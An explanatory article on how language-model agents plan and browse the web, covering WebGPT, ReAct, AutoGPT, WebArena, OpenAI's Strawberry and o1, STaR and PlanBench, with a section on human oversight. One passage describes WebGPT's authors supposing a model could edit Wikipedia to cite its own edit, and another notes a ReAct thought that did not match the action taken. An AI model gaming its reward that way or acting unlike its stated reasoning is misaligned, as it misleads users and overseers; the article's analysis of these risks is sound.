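# Planning Ahead and Autonomous Web Browsing as Goals for Reasoning Models

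## What planning and autonomous browsing mean for a language model

Since about 2021, AI companies have worked to make their language models plan ahead and browse the web autonomously. A model that plans ahead considers later actions when choosing its next one. A model that browses autonomously navigates websites without a person choosing the pages or buttons. A 2024 internal OpenAI document listed both abilities as goals for the company's upcoming reasoning models. In October 2026, OpenAI said it would train its frontier models without live internet access, and Anthropic removed that access from its internal evaluations.

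### Models, reasoning and agents

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. It produces an answer by repeatedly predicting a piece and adding it to the text. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a higher score more likely. In one common method, which Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in a survey of the field, the model produces a group of answers to the same question and each answer receives a score. The training update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

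An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. A web agent's actions include searching, opening pages, clicking and filling in forms. Ordinary software, called the harness, passes each action to a browser and returns the result to the model. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks. They could not tell how much of the ability to finish such tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness, and they rank this as the field's most consequential open measurement problem.

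### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to add the best-rated novel of 2024 to the basket at an online shop. Researchers usually model such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions made without seeing the whole situation.

At step *t* the website is in some state sₜ, which includes the basket, the stock records and the code running behind the page. The agent sees only an observation oₜ, such as a screenshot, the page's underlying code, or a text outline of its buttons and links. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) treats the state as hidden because pages change, sometimes on their own and sometimes because of the agent's actions, and because the agent has no access to the browser's full internal state.

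The history hₜ holds the observations so far and the agent's earlier reasoning and actions. The policy π is the rule that turns a history into a next action aₜ, and in a web agent the language model serves as the policy. *WebUncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) represents an action as an element, an operation and an optional value, such as the search box, "type" and "novels 2024". The site then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ by rules the agent does not know, and the loop repeats.

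A goal test decides whether the final state satisfies the user's instruction. In *AMBER* (2026), the reward is either 1 or 0, so a basket containing the second-best novel scores the same as an empty one. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) object that such scoring is too coarse, because an agent that finds four of five requested reviews gets no credit. An attempt can also end without reaching the goal. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), an attempt ends when the agent decides to stop, takes an action that causes an error, repeats itself too often, or reaches a step limit.

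Reasoning enters the loop as a separate term. Liu and colleagues split the policy in two:

π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = π_reason(zₜ | hₜ) × π_exec(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here zₜ is the chain of thought at step *t*. The model writes zₜ based on the history, then chooses the action aₜ based on both the history and zₜ. ReAct, an early prompting method, alternates reasoning and actions in this way. Only aₜ is sent to the website, so an agent can consider a purchase in its chain of thought and reject it without affecting the shop.

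The formula also assumes that the agent has its whole history, which is often not true in practice. A few dozen web pages can contain more text than a model can take in at once, so the agents in *TimeWarp* (2026) keep only the latest page and their own earlier responses. As a result, they can no longer check what they wrote about an earlier page against the page itself.

### Three things called planning

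Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and distinguish it from execution, which is carrying out those steps. Work on web agents covers three different activities that count as planning under this definition.

One way for an agent to plan is to turn the instruction into a list of subgoals before it starts using the site. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the agent then carries out each subgoal as a series of clicks and keystrokes. The list helps the agent keep track of the whole task, but it may rest on wrong assumptions about the site. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that planned to narrow an Amazon search with a "Publication Year" filter. The sidebar had no such filter, and the attempt failed.

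Planning can also mean comparing possible actions before taking one. The agent lists several actions, predicts the page each would lead to, and scores each predicted page from 0 to 1 by how close it seems to the goal. It then continues exploring from the page with the highest score. This method, called tree search, is also used in chess programs and takes a lot of computation. It depends on good predictions, because an agent on a live shopping site can't test the "place order" button without risking a real purchase.

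The last is revising after new information. In the extreme case, a step-by-step agent decides what to do anew on every page. It copes with a missing filter, but it can lose track of the overall task. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that picked the highest-rated book on the current page without sorting the whole catalogue by rating. A milder version keeps a written plan and changes it only when the site differs from the plan's assumptions.

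Chen and colleagues argue that the best of these approaches depends on how predictable the environment is, and concede that nobody has tested this cleanly. They cite one study of tool use on well-defined data tasks, where making a full plan and revising it when needed was as accurate as planning step by step and used a third to half as much text. Websites are less orderly than these tasks. Shahnovsky and Dror knew of no established web agent that strictly followed a complete plan, so they built one and compared it with a step-by-step agent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. The step-by-step agent stayed closer to the routes that people took and succeeded on 38.41% of tasks overall. The full-plan agent did better on technical measures such as picking the right element on the page, where it scored 89%.

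Zhang and colleagues built a tree-search agent that writes out a plan when the site looks familiar and goes step by step when it does not. It solved 46.9% of WebArena tasks, against 37.6% for an earlier tree-search agent and 43.1% for the best rival. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024. The lead of under four points over the best rival is modest support for switching between the two methods.

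### Degrees of web access

"Browsing" is just as loose a term. In its narrowest sense, it means searching and quoting the results. An earlier version of OpenAI's developer documentation described a mode in which the model passes the user's query to a search tool and answers from the top results, with no internal planning. Microsoft recommends the same mode for quick lookups.

A model with wider access follows links and reads the pages they lead to. The current documentation for OpenAI's web search tool lists three actions: search, open a page, and find text within a page. Only reasoning models can use the last two. The model reads a result, refines its next query, and decides whether to continue. A long research run can cover many pages.

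With the widest access, the agent can click and submit forms, so it can buy, post, book and delete. A mistake can then change something that belongs to somebody else. The novel-buying agent needs this level of access.

An agent that works from stored copies of web pages can follow any number of links without sending a request to a real site. OpenAI's search tool fetches live content by default, but a developer can restrict it to stored pages with a single setting.

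### Why small errors matter over fifty steps

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step succeeds with the same probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and a single error makes the whole task fail. The chance of finishing is then *p*⁵⁰, which is 60.5% when *p* is 0.99. Even an agent that gets 95% of steps right would finish only 7.7% of the time.

If the weaker agent catches 90% of its errors and retries each of those steps once, a step can succeed on the first try (0.95) or on the retry after a caught error (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.04275). Each step then succeeds with probability 0.99275, and the task succeeds about 69.5% of the time.

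Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to calculate how long a task can be before success falls below a chosen rate *s*, which is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. The last column below uses *s* = 1/2.

| Agent | Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Step at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, no checking | 0.99 | 60.5% | 69 |
| 0.95, no checking | 0.95 | 7.7% | 14 |
| 0.95, notices 90% of errors, one retry | 0.99275 | 69.5% | 96 |
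| 0.95, notices 50% of errors, one retry | 0.97375 | 26.4% | 27 |

The careless agent that checks its work succeeds more often than the careful agent that doesn't, which is a reason to include revision in planning. A better plan also helps by needing fewer steps. If each step has a 0.95 chance of success and the agent doesn't check its work, cutting the task from 50 steps to 30 raises the overall success rate from 7.7% to 21.5%.

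The independence assumption is a large simplification. An agent that misread a page once may well misread it again on a retry. Some errors, such as paying the wrong seller, leave no chance to retry. Steps also differ in difficulty, and earlier errors can cause later ones.

Sinha and colleagues tested that last possibility with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without a chain of thought, even the best open model tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models largely avoided the problem.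 This supports building agents out of reasoning models, though adding numbers is very different from navigating an online shop.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI agent's risk of failure stays roughly constant as a task goes on. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis of the METR data had found that every model's failure rate fell as a task went on.

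Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates pooled across tasks cannot settle whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of success at every step in half of all tasks and a 95% chance in the other half. Pooled success is then 51.4% at 50 steps and 45.5% at 100. The failure rate seems to fall sharply after step 50, but only because most of the hard tasks have already failed. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao analyzed such runs for five leading models in METR's older data and found evidence against a falling failure rate, under assumptions that the data cannot check. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained its human completion times.

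Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model", which seems right. They also cite a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it went badly wrong and rarely recovered. A smooth curve such as p⁵⁰ doesn't show this split between profitable and failed runs.

### Oversight and its four points of contact

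Oversight is people's ability to see what an agent does, judge it and stop it in time. The EU AI Act requires something similar, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises as overseers' ability to watch for anomalies, intervene, and reverse or override what the system does. People oversee an agent by approving actions before they happen, watching them as they happen, reviewing them afterwards, and keeping the power to stop the agent.

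An agent that asks a person to approve every step could make fifty requests in a fifty-step task, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action in a long chain as impossible. Reviewers also do a worse job when requests are frequent or hurried, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). The usual remedy is to ask only before risky or irreversible actions, but on an unfamiliar website neither the agent nor the person may know which button has an irreversible effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking too late as "notification rather than control".

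A person watching an agent has to be able to keep up with it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that people can when agents work at superhuman speed and hand tasks to other agents. Watching a long task also means paying attention to hours of mostly uneventful clicking, and the watcher sees no more of the website's hidden state than the agent does.

After a task ends, a reviewer has time but may have thousands of actions to read, and some of their effects are on other people's servers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for intervention during the task wherever an agent can do something irreversible.

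Being able to stop an agent helps only if somebody notices a problem in time. Stopping it does not recall messages it has sent or refund payments it has made, and any account it has opened on another site stays open until someone closes it.

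## 2021 to 2023: the first browsing models and prompted agents

WebGPT, which OpenAI described in December 2021, could search the web, follow links and quote what it found, and it used the quotations to answer questions in a few paragraphs. It could not send messages, make payments or open accounts. By 2023, programmers were giving newer models far more freedom, mostly without training them for the work.

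### WebGPT's text browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) started from GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent answers but could not look anything up. Most of its questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The browser was text-only. At each step, the model received a summary containing the question, the part of the page it had scrolled to and a few other details, and had to reply with one command. It could send a query to Bing, click a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage, which saved the passage with the page's title and domain name. An invalid reply used up an action but did nothing. The model had no memory of earlier steps beyond what the latest summary included.

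Browsing ended when the model gave a stop command, ran out of actions (100 in the main tests), or reached the length limit for saved quotations. The model then used the question and those quotations to write an answer.

GPT-3 had not learned these commands, so the researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to predict each command the person gave. This method, called imitation learning, can teach a model to browse like the demonstrators, but gives little reason to expect it to browse better than they do.

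To go further, the researchers had people compare about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers and choose the better one. They used most of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score *r*. The difference between two scores predicts how often people would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

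The best version of WebGPT researched and answered each question 64 times, and the reward model picked the answer with the highest score. People preferred these answers to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning against the same reward model, which won only 58% of such comparisons and added little when they combined it with the 64 attempts. They left it out of their main models. (Reinforcement learning on browsing became important later, in 2025.)

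Picking the best of 64 attempts discards the ones that went wrong instead of repairing them. This is harmless when the model has only read some pages, but a shopping agent can't place 64 orders and keep the best one.

### What people thought of the answers

Judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with the demonstrators. Reddit answers mostly lack references, so judges find them hard to check, and Reddit writers often aimed for a simple explanation rather than a well-sourced one.

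The 56% measures what persuaded the judges, who mostly checked whether the quotations supported the answer. The researchers concede that this rewards a model for picking quotations that look convincing, even when they don't fairly represent the evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, 75% of the best model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. When asked whether wishing for something brings success, the model found a website claiming that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and repeated the claim in its answer.

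### An early warning about web access

WebGPT had live web access during training as well as in use. Nakano and colleagues considered what could happen if a similar model could also fill in forms. It could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, then quote its own edit. Even if no demonstrator showed it how, the model could discover this trick during reinforcement learning, and if the trick scored well, training would probably make it more common. This would be reward hacking, or earning the score in a way the designers did not intend.

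The WebGPT paper judged the danger from its model to be very low, because the model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and was far too weak to get around those limits. But the paper argued that the burden of proving safety should grow with a model's capabilities, "even at train time". It also suggested tripwire tests to catch a model early if it starts exploiting its access. The paper came out almost five years before OpenAI said it would train its frontier models without the live internet.

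### ReAct: reasoning between actions

WebGPT read a page and issued a command without writing out any reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added written reasoning and skipped most of the training. It prompted PaLM, a Google language model, with one to six worked examples.

Their method adds writing a thought to the agent's ordinary actions, such as searching and clicking. If A is the set of ordinary actions and L is the set of all possible texts, the agent chooses from A ∪ L. A text chosen from L is a thought, and it stays in the record that the model reads before its next choice. The model can use thoughts to break up the task, note what it has finished or change its plan.

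One of their tests was *WebShop* (2022), a simulated online shop with about 1.18 million real products. WebShop's contribution was automatic feedback at scale: the software scores each purchase by how well it matches the instruction, so nobody has to judge it. In one run, the instruction asked for a sixteen-pack of apple-cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The agent proceeded as follows:

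1. It searched for the product. The first results were strawberry-banana crisps at $85, a variety pack of fruit snacks, and some banana crisps.
2. It wrote a thought rejecting the first result for its flavour and the second because it wasn't banana chips. The third had the wrong flavour too, but the agent decided to check it first.
3. It opened the third result, whose page offered apple cinnamon among the flavours and packs of 6, 8 or 16.
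4. It wrote a thought that the item had suitable options and seemed good to buy.
5. It selected apple cinnamon and the pack of 16, and bought them.

The purchase got full marks. When the same model did not generate thoughts, it opened the listing for the $85 crisps, bought them, and scored 0.125 out of 1.

In step 4, the thought mentions the pack of 6, but the agent then clicked on the pack of 16. Someone who read only the reasoning would have been wrong about what the agent ordered. One slip proves little, but it shows that a written thought need not match the action that follows.

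Over 500 shopping instructions, ReAct bought a fully matching product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for the version without thoughts and 29.1% for an agent trained on 1,012 human demonstrations. Expert shoppers succeeded 59.6% of the time, and they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

The benefit was less clear on questions that required facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting without access to Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed attempts from each method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble finding a better query.

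*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts were responsible for the gains. It tested ReAct on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game about household chores that Yao and colleagues had also used. It found that ReAct's success depended on worked examples that closely resembled the task at hand, and that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance. The objection has some force, because Yao and colleagues had chosen examples of the same type of chore as the one they were testing. But the examples don't fully explain their result, because their version without thoughts used the same ones, and its best prompt solved 45% of the chores, against 71% for ReAct's best. A good part of ReAct's score probably still came from the examples, which suggests it would do worse on unfamiliar websites.

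### AutoGPT and the open-ended loop

In March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop until it reached a goal. Richards had wanted an agent to email him AI news every day, as Fast Company reported, but found that existing models struggled with long-term planning. He tried to fix this by building software around the model. AutoGPT quickly became popular on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and people put it to uses including market research and software development.

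Auto-GPT's user supplied a goal at the start and no step-by-step guidance after that. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) reports that at each step the model wrote down its thoughts, reasoning, a plan and a criticism of its own work, and then chose a tool, such as a web search. The program also kept a long-term memory outside the model and retrieved parts of it when they seemed relevant. Weng (2023) describes the same combination of planning, memory and tools as a general design for agents, with self-criticism as a way to learn from past mistakes.

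In practice, the self-criticism often failed to help. *Agents on the Brain*, a review of such programs by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes agents that kept repeating one task because they couldn't detect when to step back. Others invented a nonsensical step and got stuck on it, with little outside feedback to correct them. Chatterjee's *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* reports that AutoGPT could run for long periods without producing a result, and that many developers thought it unfit for production use.

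Long runs also produced more text than the model could take in. *Some Notes of LLM Agents*, a summary of Weng's essay, points out that retrieving stored text works less well than having all of it in view. If the program fails to retrieve a note that a subtask is finished, the agent may repeat the subtask or lose track of its purpose. The summary also says that agents have trouble adjusting a plan after an unexpected error. An early mistake then stays in the plan, and later steps build on it.

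Most of these reports give impressions rather than failure counts. Yang and colleagues tested the AutoGPT design on 50 WebShop instructions. With GPT-4, it completed 24% of them correctly, against 22.7% for a small model trained on human shopping, a difference of less than one purchase in 50 tasks. GPT-4 bought something in 34 cases, but 22 of those purchases did not fully meet the instruction. GPT-3.5, an older model, got 12% right.

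They also tried adding advice at each step. When the small shopping model supplied five suggestions, GPT-4's success rate rose to 32%. When GPT-3.5 received one random suggestion, its success rate fell from 12% to 6%, the same as a rule that always buys the first search result. The samples are small, but the results suggest that these agents depended heavily on the quality of the information they were given and were poor at rejecting bad advice.

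### WebArena and the gap between GPT-4 and people

By mid-2023, researchers needed a better benchmark for such agents because WebShop covered only one kind of site. *Mind2Web* (2023) added pages from real websites. These pages can contain thousands of elements, so its agent used a small model to narrow them down before a larger model chose among them. The benchmark has over 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, according to *Synapse* (2023), which also used it. Some sites and subject areas were kept out of training to test agents on unfamiliar ones. But the pages were recordings, so an agent could not leave the recorded sequence of actions and then recover.

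*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced four working websites that researchers could run on their own computers: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing an online store. It also included a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. This setup avoided the changing content and anti-bot checks of the live web, and researchers could reset the sites to the same starting state. One of its 812 tasks was to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a short route between them on the map, and add the route to a file on the code-sharing site.

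The checks evaluate only the outcome, not the steps the agent took. If the task is a question, software compares the agent's answer with a reference, and GPT-4 judges answers that could take many forms. If the task is to change something, a program inspects the site afterwards. When the task is to ask the New York forum whether one needs a car in the city, for example, the program finds the newest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the phrase "a car in NYC". Because the program checks only that post, an agent that deleted somebody else's post along the way would still pass.

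GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the WebArena tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170, taking 110 seconds per task on average. About half of the students' failures were fairly minor, such as giving only a name when the task asked for a name and an email address. Later systems beat every model score from these years. On WebArena, for example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the best agents at around 35–45%, and the tree-search agent of Zhang and colleagues did slightly better.

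GPT-4 might solve one task and fail a close variant. On the code-sharing site, for instance, copying one named project was easy, but copying all of Facebook's projects meant repeating the same steps many times. The researchers had written many tasks by filling in the blanks of a template, and GPT-4 solved every version for only four of 61 templates.

### Why better prompts were not enough

Some of the WebArena tasks were impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop did not list. Zhou and colleagues first told the models to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Without that instruction, its success on possible tasks rose from 8.63% to 13.02%, but it recognised only 44.44% of the impossible ones, down from 77.78%. The researchers suspected that the models lacked the ability to explore and to recover from failure.

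In an ALFWorld run reported by Yao and colleagues, an agent that didn't write out its thoughts had to clean a knife and put it on a counter. It found the knife but tried to wash it before walking to the sink, and received a message that nothing had happened. The agent then went round the kitchen, tried to pick up knives, and tried again to wash the first one from the wrong place. It kept repeating this sequence even though it could read every earlier failure in its record of the run.

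ReAct's thoughts helped in that run because the agent wrote down that its next step was to go to the sink. In another run, ReAct failed after writing something false in a thought. The agent didn't correct the error itself, but it finished the task after a person deleted the false sentence and added a few hints to a later thought.

Yao and colleagues also trained smaller models on 3,000 of ReAct's successful attempts at the Wikipedia questions. A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, beat every prompting method they tried on a 62-billion-parameter model. They did not test whether training made the models better at recovering from errors, and examples of success may not teach much about that. Prompts could make a model write plans and criticise itself, but in these years prompting alone did not make it recover reliably from its mistakes.

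## 2024: planning and browsing become stated goals

By 2024, OpenAI was trying to make its models plan ahead through training rather than prompts. In July, *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (Tong and Paul, 2024) described a secret project at the company. The Reuters report drew on unnamed sources and an internal OpenAI document that Reuters had seen in May.

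### The Strawberry document

According to one source, OpenAI wanted its models to "plan ahead enough to navigate the internet autonomously and reliably" for what the company called deep research. The document also listed long-horizon tasks as a target. In such a task, a model has to work out a plan and then carry out many actions in turn over what Reuters calls "an extended period". OpenAI was training and evaluating models for this on a "deep-research" dataset. A computer-using agent, or CUA, would help the models browse and could act on what they found. The company also planned to test the models on the work of software and machine learning engineers.

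These are aims rather than methods, and Reuters could not find out what the dataset contained, how long "an extended period" meant, or how close Strawberry was to release. The source called the plan a work in progress, and OpenAI's spokesperson did not directly address questions about it. Tong and Paul do not report how people would supervise a model that acts on its own findings.

The project's earlier name was Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned a few days later. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. OpenAI then acknowledged Q* in an internal email, according to Fortune (2023), which adds that the system could reportedly ace basic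 mathematical tests. That suggests some ability to reason, but falls far short of a threat to humanity. In early 2024, two of Tong and Paul's sources saw what OpenAI staff told them were demonstrations of Q*, in which the system answered science and maths questions that commercial models could not.

### Reasons for wanting both abilities

Models in 2024 could summarise dense texts quickly but often failed at tic-tac-toe, and they made things up when a problem was too hard. The researchers Tong and Paul interviewed generally agreed that reasoning would let a model plan ahead and reliably work through problems with many steps. They hoped such a model could make scientific discoveries and plan and build new software. Earlier that year, Altman had said that "the most important areas of progress will be around reasoning ability".

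In the Strawberry plan, browsing depended on planning. Research requires both, because a model has to browse to find information that it didn't learn in training and that its user didn't supply, and it gets lost among web pages if it can't plan, as AutoGPT did.

OpenAI also placed reasoning before action on a scale that it showed to employees the same week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) broke the news, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the five levels:

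1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) reports that a level 2 model, or reasoner, would solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. A level 3 model, or agent, could spend several days acting for a user, according to PYMNTS. The scale therefore introduces web use only at level 3, once a model can already reason without it.

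OpenAI meant the scale to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Goldman objected that AGI doesn't appear in any of the five levels. Axios doubted that "human-level problem solving" was any easier to specify than AGI. That doubt seems right, since the names alone don't establish which test a model would have to pass to count as a reasoner.

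### STaR: learning from reasoning that worked

One unnamed source told Reuters that Strawberry resembled the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method from Stanford. The comparison doesn't establish that OpenAI used STaR, but the method is a simple example of how a model can improve its reasoning by practising.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted to avoid paying people to write thousands of worked solutions. They started with a trained language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. Their method then repeats these steps:

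1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes a rationale (a chain of thought) and an answer for every question.
2. Software keeps the rationales that led to a correct answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the software gives it the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale that leads there.
4. The software keeps the new rationales that reach the correct answer, and removes the hint from the record.
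5. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept, and use this copy for the next round.

One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, supermarket, fruit basket and fruit market. Suppose the model reasons that grapes are a fruit and picks the fruit basket. The software discards this attempt and tells the model that the answer is the grocery cart. The model then writes that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense. The training data pairs this rationale with the original question, as if the model had written it without seeing the answer.

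Without the hint, the model learns only from questions it can already answer, and it stops improving when it can't solve any new ones.

Leaving the hints aside, STaR approximates a form of reinforcement learning. Let xᵢ be a question, yᵢ its correct answer, and r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ the model's rationale and answer. The reward 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total expected reward *J*, and the direction in which to change the model to increase it, are:

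J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) × ∇log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ)]

The last factor is the change that would make this rationale and answer more likely. If the answer is wrong, this change is multiplied by zero, which has the same effect as discarding the attempt in step 2. STaR therefore learns only from correct answers, whereas the group-scoring method described earlier also makes below-average answers less likely.

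Zelikman and colleagues applied STaR to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It scored 72.5% on a set of common-sense questions, 12.5 points more than GPT-J trained to answer directly and about the same as a model 30 times larger (73.0%). On sums with up to five digits, it scored 89.5%, compared with 76.3% when trained without rationales.

Step 2 checks only the answer. A model that guesses at random among five options is right 20% of the time, and the training data then includes the reasoning that came before each lucky guess. WebArena's outcome checks have the same weakness.

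A web agent could in principle learn similarly, by attempting many tasks and training on the reasoning and clicks from successful attempts. Hints would help it less, because knowing the price of a flight doesn't show which buttons to click to find it. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, told Reuters that the method could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence, which he found "both exciting and terrifying". He had no connection with OpenAI and did not know about Strawberry. STaR's 2022 results are far more modest, and the method needs questions with known answers, which real research often lacks.

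### The case that language models cannot plan

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that language models would not reach human intelligence, however much work went into them. He told the Financial Times that such models do not understand the physical world and "cannot plan . . . hierarchically", according to OODA Loop's summary of the interview, *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*. Planning hierarchically means settling the large steps first and then breaking each into smaller ones, as when someone decides to cook dinner, then what to buy, then which aisle to visit first. The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs* reports that LeCun was pursuing a "world model" approach instead. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action.

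In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raises an objection that is easier to test. He describes language models as giant, unreliable memories that work like quick human intuition, and argues that nothing in their training suggests they can do the slow, principled reasoning that planning requires. On this view, a model that produces a good plan has probably retrieved something close to it from its training data, so it should do much worse when a familiar problem appears in unfamiliar words.

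Kambhampati and his colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022) to test language models on planning problems, chiefly from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. In the benchmark's first evaluation, even the best model, GPT-4, fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests.

### One puzzle in two vocabularies

In Blocksworld, one hand moves one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. One puzzle starts with a blue block on an orange block, and a red and a yellow block beside them on the table. The goal is to put orange on blue. The hand can't pick up orange first because blue is on top of it, so the shortest plan takes four actions.

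A planning program represents a situation as a set of facts *s*, such as "blue is on orange" and "the hand is empty". Each action *a* has preconditions Pre(*a*), facts it makes true, Add(*a*), and facts it makes false, Del(*a*). If every fact in Pre(*a*) is in *s*, the action is allowed and produces a new situation:

s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

After each action, the program removes the facts that are no longer true and adds the new ones. A plan is valid if each action is allowed when it is taken and the final facts include the goal. Software can check this with certainty.

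The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps these rules but replaces the words. "On top of" becomes "craves", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) includes a disguised puzzle with the same structure as the four-block one, in which object b stands for the blue block and object c for the orange one.

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
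|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast object b from object c |
| 2 | Put blue on the table | Succumb object b |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome object c from object b |

The change doesn't affect ordinary planning software, which ignores what the words mean, but language models did much worse. Of the models Valmeekam and colleagues had tested before September 2024, the best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary puzzles, but none reached 5% on the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when its prompt included a full translation back into blocks. These results fit Kambhampati's view well.

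### o1 in September 2024

OpenAI released the first Strawberry models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. It presented them as a new series for complex reasoning and hid their chain of thought from users. Valmeekam and colleagues ran o1-preview on PlanBench within a week. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) later added puzzles from Logistics, a domain about delivering packages.

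| Puzzles | Best earlier language model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 to 16 steps | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same puzzles in disguise | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| The same puzzles with random strings for words | 0% | 37.3% |
| Larger Blocksworld puzzles, 20 to 40 steps | not given | 23.6% |
| Logistics | not given | 94% |
| Logistics with random strings for words | not given | 52% |

The results on random strings are hard to explain as retrieval, because the researchers had just generated them. But o1-preview was much less reliable on longer problems. Its success rate began to fall on puzzles that needed more than about 10 steps, and most of the larger puzzles it solved needed fewer than 28.

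This is a steeper fall than compounding errors would produce. Suppose o1-preview always aimed for the shortest plan and was equally likely to succeed at every step. Even if every small puzzle had taken only two steps, a 97.8% success rate would mean about 98.9% per step, and at least 64% success on 40-step puzzles. The model actually solved 23.6% of the puzzles that took 20 to 40 steps. Each step was probably harder in these larger puzzles, which had up to 20 blocks rather than at most five. The researchers suspected that this early version also had a limit on how much reasoning it could write.

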